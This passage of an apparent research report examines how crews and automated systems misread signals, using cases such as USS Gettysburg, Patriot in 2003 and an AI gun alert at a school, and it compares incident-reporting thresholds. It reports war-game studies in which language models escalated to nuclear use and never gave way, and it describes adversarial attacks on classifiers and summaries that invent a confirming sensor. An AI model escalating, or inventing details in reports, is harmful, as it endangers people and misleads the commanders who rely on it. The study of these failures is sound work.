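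La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had turned a description of some unusually careful organisations into a theory that promised safety. The Berkeley group had not claimed that such organisations never fail, or that any organisation could copy them. The correction is fair, but it leaves open whether warning centres are among the careful organisations. NORAD did make real changes after June 1980, but by then the same circuit had failed three times.

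Both theories are compatible with the absence of accidental war, so that absence can't decide between them. A better test is whether the same kind of error recurs after an organisation has learned of it. That requires a record of the errors people caught and the conditions under which they caught them.

### Cases in which crews fired

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American warship, USS Stark, whose captain had not fired. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, found that some of the Vincennes crew reported the airliner descending towards the ship while the ship's Aegis combat system recorded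 a steady climb. He thought stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part.

The machine's altitude reading was therefore correct, and people under attack misread it. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch of the missiles. The frigate USS Sides, which was not in the gun battle, tracked the same aircraft from nearby, and her captain judged that it was not a threat. This compares only two ships, with different crews and equipment, but the contrast is consistent with expectation and time pressure having mattered.

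The downing of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shows what can happen when a faulty reading goes uncorrected for hours. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American forces used. Expecting a counterstrike, it put its air defences on their highest alert and placed missile units near Tehran's international airport, but kept the airport open. The airliner took off at 6:12, and a missile crew shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

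The Government of Canada team thinks the operator had probably failed to align his unit's direction indicator. A 105-degree error would have made an aircraft leaving the airport to his southeast appear to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. In its report, Iran blames the operator and maintains that he fired without the required approval. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this claim, but it also blames the command above him. Iranian officials had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "low". Their only safeguard for departing flights was military approval of each one before engine start, and they did not warn airlines of the alert. Links between the operator and his command may also have failed under the load.

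Eight other flights had left the airport since Iran fired its missiles. Iran says the unit became misaligned when it moved at 4:54, and four of the eight left after that. The team concludes that these four probably also showed up in the wrong direction, and that each was at risk of the same misidentification. It thinks the operator and his command very likely discussed earlier flights and missed the fault. These inferences come from the government of a country that lost 55 citizens and is seeking reparations, and only Iran holds the full evidence. But if they are right, there were at least four near-misses in the 78 minutes before the shot, all with the same cause. A report on any of them could have led to the unit being taken out of service, if it had arrived within minutes.

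The USS Gettysburg case is much better documented, and in it the same kind of mistake led to three outcomes. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024 (early on the 22nd in the Red Sea), the cruiser mistook F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles. It shot one down, and both crew members ejected safely. It fired at another and missed. It targeted a third without firing, according to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

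U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) confirms the second shot and calls it a "near miss". In the crew's testimony, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit his afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the jet. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet, which is consistent with the crew's account because the jet is about 60 feet long.

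Unlike other accounts, The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile was deactivated before impact. If someone on the ship did this, a barrier worked, though very late. The quoted testimony suggests that the miss was more likely due to chance and the pilot's flying. The crew felt the jet shake as the missile passed and saw it explode in the water. The investigators found that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. Both shots came within about the first minute.

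All the effects of alert were present that night. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and they responded to that day's American strikes earlier than the crew expected. Gettysburg's watch team believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio (IFF) was faulty, and the team didn't know it. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share positions, was also faulty. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems too.

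Being on alert does not by itself explain these failures. The IFF and Link 16 faults went back weeks, and Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available and that action at several levels could have prevented it. Each fault was a precursor, and TWZ reports that people had not properly reported them up the chain of command. A Navy officer later told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers but existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. A broken IFF set would have been a maintenance problem in a quiet sea, but in the Red Sea that month it left returning pilots dependent on whether a tired crew remembered that they were still in the air.

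The 2026 war with Iran has produced at least one confirmed misidentification. On 2 March, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) quotes a US Central Command statement confirming this and saying that Kuwait had acknowledged it. The details are less certain. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes all three losses to missiles from one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian summary of the same reporting, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, the error occurred when the jets were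 classified, and the pilot did not catch it. None of these accounts establishes whether software classified the jets as hostile.

Iran's military claimed in December that American forces had shot down one of their own F-16s near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command said it was investigating the cause, according to Geo News' *US F-16 shot down by friendly fire near Hormuz, claims Iran military* (2026). This later claim does not yet belong on the list because Iran has not proved it and has an obvious interest in making it.

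These cases, like the Patriot missile crews' shooting of allied aircraft in 2003, show how being on alert can turn a misreading into a shot, but not how often it does. Crews rarely have loaded weapons and permission to fire except on alert, so almost any list of mistaken shots will come from alerts. A fair estimate would compare misreadings that crews caught on alert with those they caught in calm periods. Public records of misreadings caught on alert are scarce, and the third jet that Gettysburg targeted is known only because the ship had just fired at two others.

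### Grading the same error differently

A reporting threshold that ignores alert state will grade identical errors the same even when one is more dangerous. Suppose that in peacetime a false missile track must get past three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten, as in the earlier invented example. It then has a one in a thousand chance of causing an unwarranted action. Suppose also that on alert, commanders delegate the decision to fire, which removes one barrier, and that expectation and haste make each of the other two fail one time in four. The chance is now one in sixteen, about 60 times higher. If an operator catches the track at the first check in both cases, the two reports will look the same on a form that asks only about the error and its outcome.

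A report would need to record who had authority to fire, how long they had to decide, and which checks were working when the misreading occurred, because the official alert level is not enough to distinguish a more dangerous misreading from a less dangerous one. In October 1962, DEFCON 2 described Strategic Air Command's readiness, but it did not show that Volk Field's klaxon was wired incorrectly or that nobody was warning Moorestown about satellites. On Gettysburg, the relevant facts were that the captain could fire within a minute and that IFF was not working.

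Reports also need to arrive sooner when forces are on alert. In peacetime, a weekly report might be soon enough to fix a misaligned radar, but in the case of flight 752 it would have arrived days after the crash. Crews on alert have the least time to write, so a stricter rule for them would probably have to start with a call to take the faulty equipment out of use and leave the written account until later.

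## How do automated and AI systems misread signals, and which errors leave no alarm behind?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is an air defence system that finds objects by radar, classifies them with software and fires missiles at those labelled hostile. Both times the screen showed an enemy missile where there was none, and the crew believed it. The Army had already seen similar errors in tests and exercises, but nobody had been hurt.

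### Two aircraft taken for missiles

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop only to stop a shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a wasted shot would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in the lower sky, where there are friendly aircraft as well as missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the Army never fully grasped this difference.

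The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many contributing faults. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were so broad that a landing Tornado met them. Criteria based on Iraq's missiles would have been much tighter. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that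 all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have changed the label if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds. FlightGlobal reports that the crew had less than a minute and up to 50 tracks to monitor, and that the same battery had hit a real missile the day before. The figures may measure different parts of the engagement. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

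After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Under the new arrangement, that order was enough to make the first available launcher fire, because the batteries were still in automatic mode. In Hawley's account, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

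In Central Command's account, reported by the Washington Post in 2004 and reproduced in the AI Incident Database, operators at two batteries and a command centre instead all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The difference affects the remedy, because better classification of aircraft would not prevent a false track where there is no aircraft.

### What the Army knew beforehand

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance after the war. In its public summary, the board wrote that the encrypted IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and that it was "puzzled" that this had never led to a proper repair.

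The classification errors had also appeared before. Hawley (2007) reviewed twenty years of reports on how soldiers worked with the system and found that a series of operational tests had shown it mislabelling tracks. Developers only partly corrected the errors in software, and crew training did not cover them. Officials assumed operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Officials dismissed many of the problems as training matters to fix later, and most were never fixed.

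Hawley knows only of anecdotes about "close calls" in Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very confident in Patriot after the war, and his warning about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper the following year had no effect. His account is partly about his own vindication, but the Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training to trust its software.

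The errors continued after 2003. A 2006 test of software meant to correct them produced more simulated shootings of friendly aircraft. Hawley says the request to field that software mostly did not address the human errors. In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A reporting rule that covered only live operations would have missed nearly all of this evidence.

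Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of eleven by US units, or 18%. The Defense Science Board cites some 41,000 coalition sorties, which makes two losses about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but neither includes the friendly aircraft that the software briefly labelled as missiles and no crew fired at. Counting those would have revealed the danger before the first shot.

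The automation also worked as the Army intended. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. After the second accident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that, but Hawley thinks the restriction took Patriot out of the fight, because such missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission.

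An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers made ready. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ding (2024) also points to an earlier cause, a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and finds that software decisions contributed to the Vincennes shooting too. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues more generally that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. If they are right, a report that records only what the operator did will often leave out the cause.

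### How machine labels go wrong

Hawley calls Patriot's hand-written engagement rules brittle, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A machine-learning classifier derives its rules from examples, which lets it handle more variety, but it can be brittle too. Unless its designers add an "unknown" output, it assigns every input to one of its existing categories. If its training data contained only warheads, satellites and common debris, it will label a new kind of rocket stage as one of those three, perhaps with a high score. The operator sees an ordinary label and no sign that the object is unlike anything in the training data.

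Sensors, like barriers, protect much less when their errors share a cause. If two sensors each falsely report a missile one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will do so at once one time in 10,000. If a tenth of their errors share a cause, such as interference or a common software library, this will happen about eleven times as often. The two batteries and the command centre may have had the same problem in 2003, since three teams agreeing about one faulty track provide only one piece of evidence.

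Fusion software makes shared errors harder to see. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, states that the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to fuse early-warning data. An analyst who sees "three sources" beside a fused track needs to know whether two of them took their data from the third.

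Adversaries can cause misreadings on purpose. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Lohn, Khan and colleagues, describes attacks that use a neural network's internal parameters to calculate small changes to an input that make the network mislabel it. In one demonstration, a pattern on a 3D-printed turtle fooled an image classifier. An attacker needs the parameters or a good imitation of them, and a plain decoy may be cheaper. Either way, a deception that a crew catches looks like an accidental false alarm. Only comparing many such alarms could show that a rival was testing the system, which is a reason to record even those that nobody took seriously.

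Language models can make an error that a radar classifier cannot. Because they generate text from learned patterns of language, they can add details that were not in the source. Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise these models for writing briefings and reports. A watch log might record that the second radar was out of service, while the commander reads in a generated summary that the second radar confirmed the track. The commander would then believe that a barrier had worked when it was absent. No public record shows this happening in a warning centre, but the error would leave no sign if nobody compared the summary with its source.

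### Armed police after a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, a security camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed 16-year-old Taki Allen holding a bag of crisps after football practice. Omnilert's AI software flagged the bag as a possible gun.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06 three safety officials, one of them from the police department, had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal told the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. According to a November 2026 lawsuit summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, made Allen and three friends kneel and handcuffed them.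 No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The human check worked within two minutes, but police still came. The software had sent the alert to the reviewers and, for information only, to administrators at the same time, and the cancellation followed in a separate message. The state's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had no training on the system and had not noticed the cancellation, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline contradicts this.

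A misreading is safely caught only once everyone who received the alert knows it was wrong. A report filed at 7:06 would have described a false alarm that trained staff dismissed in two minutes, with no harm done. But the alert was still on the principal's phone, and from there it reached the police, bypassing the reviewers.

People also disagreed about the image. Omnilert's staff had looked at it before the district did and forwarded it within seconds, and the company later said that it closely resembled a gun. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the superintendent as saying that the program "did what it was supposed to do". She was right in a sense, because Omnilert designed the software to send anything that might be a gun to a person. A rule that required reports only of malfunctions would therefore not have covered this event, in which police pointed guns at teenagers.

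The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the Inspector General found 99% of the system's alerts in the county's schools were false. The students' lawyer puts the number of false alerts at 12 a day, which averages one per camera every 19 months across the district's 7,000 or so cameras. Most alerts are false even though each camera rarely raises one, because real guns are rarer still.

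According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. A score is calibrated if nine in ten of the alerts scored at 90% turn out to be right. It can be calibrated on test data and badly wrong in use. Suppose that half the objects in a test set are guns. A calibrated score of 90% then means that such an image is nine times as likely to come from a gun as from something else. Where guns are rarer, the same image is much weaker grounds for alarm:

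| Share of guns among the objects examined | Chance that an object scored at 90% is a gun |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

These shares are invented, and Omnilert may not intend its rating as a probability. The 99% also covers alerts at every score, so it does not give the error rate for those at 90%. But someone who reads "90%" on a phone will probably conclude that the object is almost certainly a gun. A missile-warning tool that showed "confidence-scored alerts", as the Pentagon wants, would have a worse version of this problem, because real attacks are rarer than guns in schools.

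Omnilert defends its low alarm threshold by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The concern is reasonable, since its software did not detect the hidden gun that a student brought to Antioch High School in Nashville before a deadly shooting in January 2025. The Baltimore Banner reported that the Baltimore County school district said the Inspector General's report affirmed the district's own review. The report recommended more training and fewer recipients for each alert. A few weeks after the Kenwood alert, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, where officers found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

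### An earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the public earthquake warning system for the American West Coast, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded the alert as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The US Geological Survey, which runs the system, withdrew the event.

ShakeAlert sends alerts without human review because a warning has to arrive before the shaking does. Its main detection methods look for sudden changes in ground motion and fit them to models of how earthquakes spread, rather than using trained neural networks. There is no public evidence that machine learning caused the false alert, which belongs with Patriot as a failure of conventional automation. The distinction made no difference to the people whose phones went off, and a reporting rule that depended on it would have covered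 the incident with the bag of crisps but missed the false earthquake alert.

### Do people believe the machine too readily?

Hawley (2007) describes the Patriot culture before the war as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". He considers the crews' behaviour a case of automation bias produced by years of design, training and staffing decisions. Kenwood is evidence against automation bias, since three officials rejected the machine's label within two minutes and even the principal reportedly wrote that the object might not be a weapon. She passed the alert on out of caution and because she had missed a message.

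Single cases cannot show how common the tendency is. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave some of them a suggestion, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They also varied the adviser's stated reliability and measured each participant's knowledge of AI.

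People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected how much they trusted AI.

The experiment cannot establish that a short introductory course is worse than none, though this result might suggest it. The researchers assigned the advice at random but not the knowledge, and people who have picked up a little about AI may differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, with nothing at stake and no pressure from a commander. Trained officers might be more sceptical, or they might have learned to trust their equipment, as the Patriot crews had. Still, the tendency varied so much between people that the conditional probability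 of an unwarranted action depends on who is at the screen, and testing the software alone cannot measure it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models make the decisions without a human. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

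For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, and at most they reduced the level of violence. In 86% of the games, accidents built into the game made moves more severe than the model had chosen, so its rival had to interpret an unintended escalation.

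The gap between "rare" and 95% is a reason for caution about either figure. The two studies used different models and different games. Payne placed two nuclear powers in a confrontation and gave them a ladder of moves leading up to nuclear use, while Rivera and colleagues started from a wider range of situations, including a neutral one. The rate of nuclear use therefore depends on the scenario and the available moves as well as the model. A model may also treat the exercise as fiction, in which crises tend to escalate.

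The simulations are even weaker evidence about deployed systems. No state is known to let a language model decide on the use of nuclear weapons. More likely uses are labelling objects, fusing data and writing summaries, and the games test none of these. The players received written descriptions of events instead of noisy sensor data, and no officer could telephone a radar site to check. The games do show that a language model asked for advice under pressure cannot be relied on to recommend restraint. To learn about misreadings, researchers would need to give trained crews a wrong machine label along with contrary evidence from another sensor, then measure how often the crews accept the label and how long they take to reject it.

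### Errors that leave no alarm

Every case so far became known because someone fired, police arrived or phones went off. Other errors have no such visible effect and may go unnoticed.

The simplest silent error is a wrong label that an operator overrides and forgets. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its label, the Tornado would have landed, and there would have been no inquiry into the missile criteria. Similar mislabelling may have happened many times among the 41,000 sorties. The Tornado's IFF failure also raised no alarm. The British inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission, yet a missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault.

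Software could find such cases if a log kept each label with its score and time, every later change of label, and what the operator did. It could search for hostile labels that ended without a shot, or for aircraft that gave no IFF reply and later landed at a friendly base. Nobody would have to decide that an event was worth writing down, which was also the strength of NORAD's conference records. The log would also need to show who had received each alert and whether they had opened the cancellation. At Kenwood, such a record could have shown by 7:07 that the principal had seen the alert but not the cancellation.

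Missed detections that cause no harm are harder to find. Suppose a student carries a gun past a camera and takes it home again, and the software raises no alert. A log of alerts would have no record of the miss. It could help only if it also kept scores below the alarm threshold and some of the original images, so that engineers could run the images through other software or compare them with what police learned later.

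Comparing two sensors' records can give a rough estimate of how many launches both missed. If one sensor detected 80 launches, the other detected 60, and 48 launches appear in both records, the first detected 80% of the launches the second did. If it detected 80% of all launches, there were 100. The two sensors together recorded 92, so both missed about eight. This estimate holds only if their misses are independent. Faint launches are hard for every sensor to detect, so the number both missed is probably higher.

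A system can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. A classifier might label aircraft as friendly because they fly along the usual return corridor, and it would be correct until the corridor moved or an enemy used it. The analyst in the opening example might likewise have rejected the false missile label because she assumed that someone was running a drill. She would have been correct that night, but the same assumption would have been disastrous during a real attack. Outcome records would list both the classifier's correct labels and her decision as successes.

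To find errors of this kind, engineers have to keep the input and the exact software version, then replay the event with one feature changed. If the system relabels a friendly aircraft as hostile when it is moved out of the corridor, the label depended on the corridor. Operators should log a short reason for each override before they learn the outcome. These reasons will not always be honest or complete, and a crew with ten seconds cannot write any. But a supervisor would learn different things from "drill suspected" and "no second sensor", even if both led to the same correct decision.

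Storing everything is impractical for sensors that run all day. A system could keep the last few minutes of raw data and save them permanently whenever sensors disagree, a label changes or a person overrides it. It would also need to save a random sample of uneventful periods, since errors that no sensor contradicts and no person notices may trigger none of these. But a small sample can't rule out rare errors. If reviewers check 300 routine labels and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 labels and find no mistakes.

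The Defense Science Board found that there was often not enough data to identify the exact causes of the 2003 accidents, even though they killed three people and were investigated several times. If a crew had hesitated for a few seconds and seen the label change, investigators would have had even less data unless the system had saved the first label.

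## How do aviation, nuclear power and armed forces decide what must be reported?

Aviation, nuclear power and the armed forces have had reporting rules for decades, and those rules use five kinds of threshold. An outcome threshold depends on how much harm an event did, and a margin threshold on how close it came to doing harm. A barrier threshold depends on which safeguards failed and which remained. A probability threshold depends on the estimated chance that the event would have ended in an accident. A named-category threshold depends on whether the type of event is on a list that officials wrote in advance.

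The choice determines how early in a chain of events reporting begins. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries and distinguished four stages: hazard, situation, near-miss and harm event. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a situation when the system meets conditions in which the flaw can matter. The miswired klaxon at Volk Field was a hazard before anyone sounded it. It became a situation when the base loaded nuclear weapons onto its fighters, and a near-miss when the pilots headed for the runway. An outcome rule would have required no report at any of these points.

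### Outcome: injuries and dollars

The US armed forces grade mishaps by injuries and repair bills. Naval Safety Command publishes the current limits, which took effect in October 2019:

| Class | Property damage | Injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
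| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Time off work beyond the day of the injury |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Other injury serious enough for the official injury log |
| E | Less than $25,000 | Any lesser injury |

Under the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), a unit first checks whether an event caused death, injury, illness or property damage. If it caused none of these, it was not a mishap, the procedure ends, and the unit should "consider" treating the event as a near miss under its own service's guidance. The department reasonably defines a near miss as an undesired event that would have caused harm or loss "under slightly different circumstances", but it attaches no severity class or notification deadline to near misses and leaves the rest to the services.

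Under these definitions, only one of the USS Gettysburg's three misreadings in December 2024 qualifies. The loss of the first jet was a Class A mishap. The ship's shot at the second jet missed and damaged nothing, so it was not a mishap. It was not friendly fire either, because that also requires a casualty or damaged property. The ship never fired at the third jet, so that misreading is even further from qualifying.

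A mishap's class also determines who has to look for the cause. After a Class A or B mishap that involves a weapon or information system, the office that manages the system must analyse the hazards and recommend changes, especially to reduce human error. It has no such duty after a near-miss with the same cause. Patriot mislabelled tracks in tests before 2003, but nobody was hurt, so a rule of this kind would not have required its designers to re-examine the software.

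The instruction excludes damage or injury from enemy action, including from manoeuvres in response to "a perceived hostile threat". On one reading, a crew that damaged its aircraft while dodging a missile that existed only on a display would have no mishap to report. The exemption makes sense in real combat, where commanders don't want to file a safety form for all minor damage, but it is a problem when the threat was a false alarm.

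The dollar limits also change over time. The Department of Defense's *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009) adjusted them before the present instruction was issued in 2011. That instruction still gives $2 million as the minimum for Class A, although the minimum rose in October 2019. An accident that cost $2.2 million would have been Class A in September 2019 and Class B a month later, with no change in how dangerous it was. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions from the renamed Department of War, still showed the 2011 instruction as current in September 2026. The instruction requires units to notify a division of US Joint Forces Command within 48 hours of a friendly fire incident, but the Pentagon closed that command in 2011, and a successor presumably receives the notifications now.

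Outcome thresholds remain in use because people can apply them consistently. Two clerks will agree that an aircraft is destroyed, and a commander can hardly hide it. The counts also allow comparison between services. But the threshold measures luck as well as danger, and classifying anything short of an obvious disaster takes longer than it might seem, because repair estimates take time and the department lets units reclassify a mishap as more data come in.

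### Margin: how close two aircraft came

Aviation regulators can define a near-miss partly by distance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a near midair collision as an encounter in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and a collision is possible, or in which a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The definition includes crew reports because distance alone is a poor measure of danger. Aircraft in formation may fly 50 feet apart for hours, but two jets closing head-on at 900 knots cover 500 feet in a third of a second, so they can be in danger while still much farther apart than that.

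In Britain, a pilot or controller reports an "airprox" when, in their opinion, the distance between aircraft and their positions and speeds may have compromised safety. The UK Airprox Board then studies radar recordings and statements and puts the encounter in one of five categories. Category A means that a risk of collision existed, B that safety was not assured, and C that there was no risk of collision. D covers cases with too little evidence to decide, and E those in which normal safety standards applied. The threshold for reporting is therefore low, and specialists assess the risk later. A pilot has done nothing wrong by reporting an encounter that the board later finds was safe.

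### An alarm that the crew had to obey

An American rule goes further and bases the duty to report on an automated alarm. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system (ACAS) that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will be at its closest. If that time falls below a limit, typically 15 to 35 seconds depending on altitude, the system gives the crew a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that they do not send both crews the same way.

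Part 830.5 of the federal transport regulations lists events that aircraft operators must immediately report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Most are accidents or equipment failures. Item (a)(10) covers resolution advisories given to an aircraft on an instrument flight plan when "compliance with the advisory is necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision". This wording comes from CustomsMobile, a reprint of federal regulations, as it appeared in May 2025.

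The condition about compliance makes this rule better than a limit on distance. Suppose two airliners are converging at the same altitude, 25 seconds from collision, and one receives an instruction to climb. The crew takes five seconds to respond, then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to reach that rate, the aircraft passes 500 feet above the other. That gap is just outside the FAA's 500-foot limit, but the federal rule makes the event reportable because the aircraft would have collided if the crew had done nothing.

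The same condition excludes from reporting alarms that were correct by design but unimportant. For example, an aircraft may be climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft, which is a normal separation. The collision avoidance system has no data showing that the autopilot is about to level off, so it projects the climb forward, calculates that the two aircraft will be at the same height in about 20 seconds, and may issue an advisory to slow the climb. The aircraft would have levelled off anyway, so the advisory was unnecessary and nobody has to report it.

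The NTSB took about ten years to settle on this wording. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety organisation, the board's investigators wanted to hear consistently about encounters in which crews believed they had faced a collision hazard. The board also had to meet an international standard that requires immediate notice to accident investigators of near collisions that call for an avoiding manoeuvre. It reviewed public comments on the idea in 2005 and refined it. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2010), included the test of substantial risk and also made every resolution advisory in Class A airspace reportable, whatever the risk. Class A is the high-altitude airspace in which controllers separate all traffic, so an advisory there suggested that something had already gone wrong.

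In *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2011), less than two years after the rule appeared, the NTSB proposed narrowing the second part, and in December 2015 it removed the duty to report advisories from Class A airspace. The NTSB explained that it had never meant to collect every advisory, or any from an encounter outside that airspace without a substantial risk. The remaining part requires both an advisory and a reason to think that acting on it mattered.

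That reason is hard to establish because a crew that climbs on command never sees what would have happened otherwise. The crew can often tell from the other aircraft's position, and radar and flight data can settle the question afterwards, but the operator must notify immediately and so has to make a first guess. "Substantial" also has no numerical definition. Two airlines with the same encounters could therefore submit quite different numbers of reports.

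The criterion is whether compliance was necessary, so an advisory that a crew ignored should count too if only luck kept the aircraft apart. A neighbouring item in the regulation applies the same logic to runway incursions in which a crew or driver had to take immediate corrective action, with no automated alert required.

Some dangerous encounters fall outside the rule because the system issues no advisory. The system suppresses its instructions close to the ground, where a command to descend could be fatal, so the crew of the airliner that collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 received none. The regulation also excludes aircraft that the armed forces operate.

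The collision-advisory rule in part 830.5 covers correct advisories, which are dangerous to ignore. A rule for missile warning would have to do the reverse, because a false attack warning is dangerous to obey. It would cover alarms that someone had to reject to avert a substantial risk of unwarranted action. It would keep the useful feature of part 830.5 that a report depends on both an alarm and a human decision that mattered.

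### Barriers: what still stood in the way

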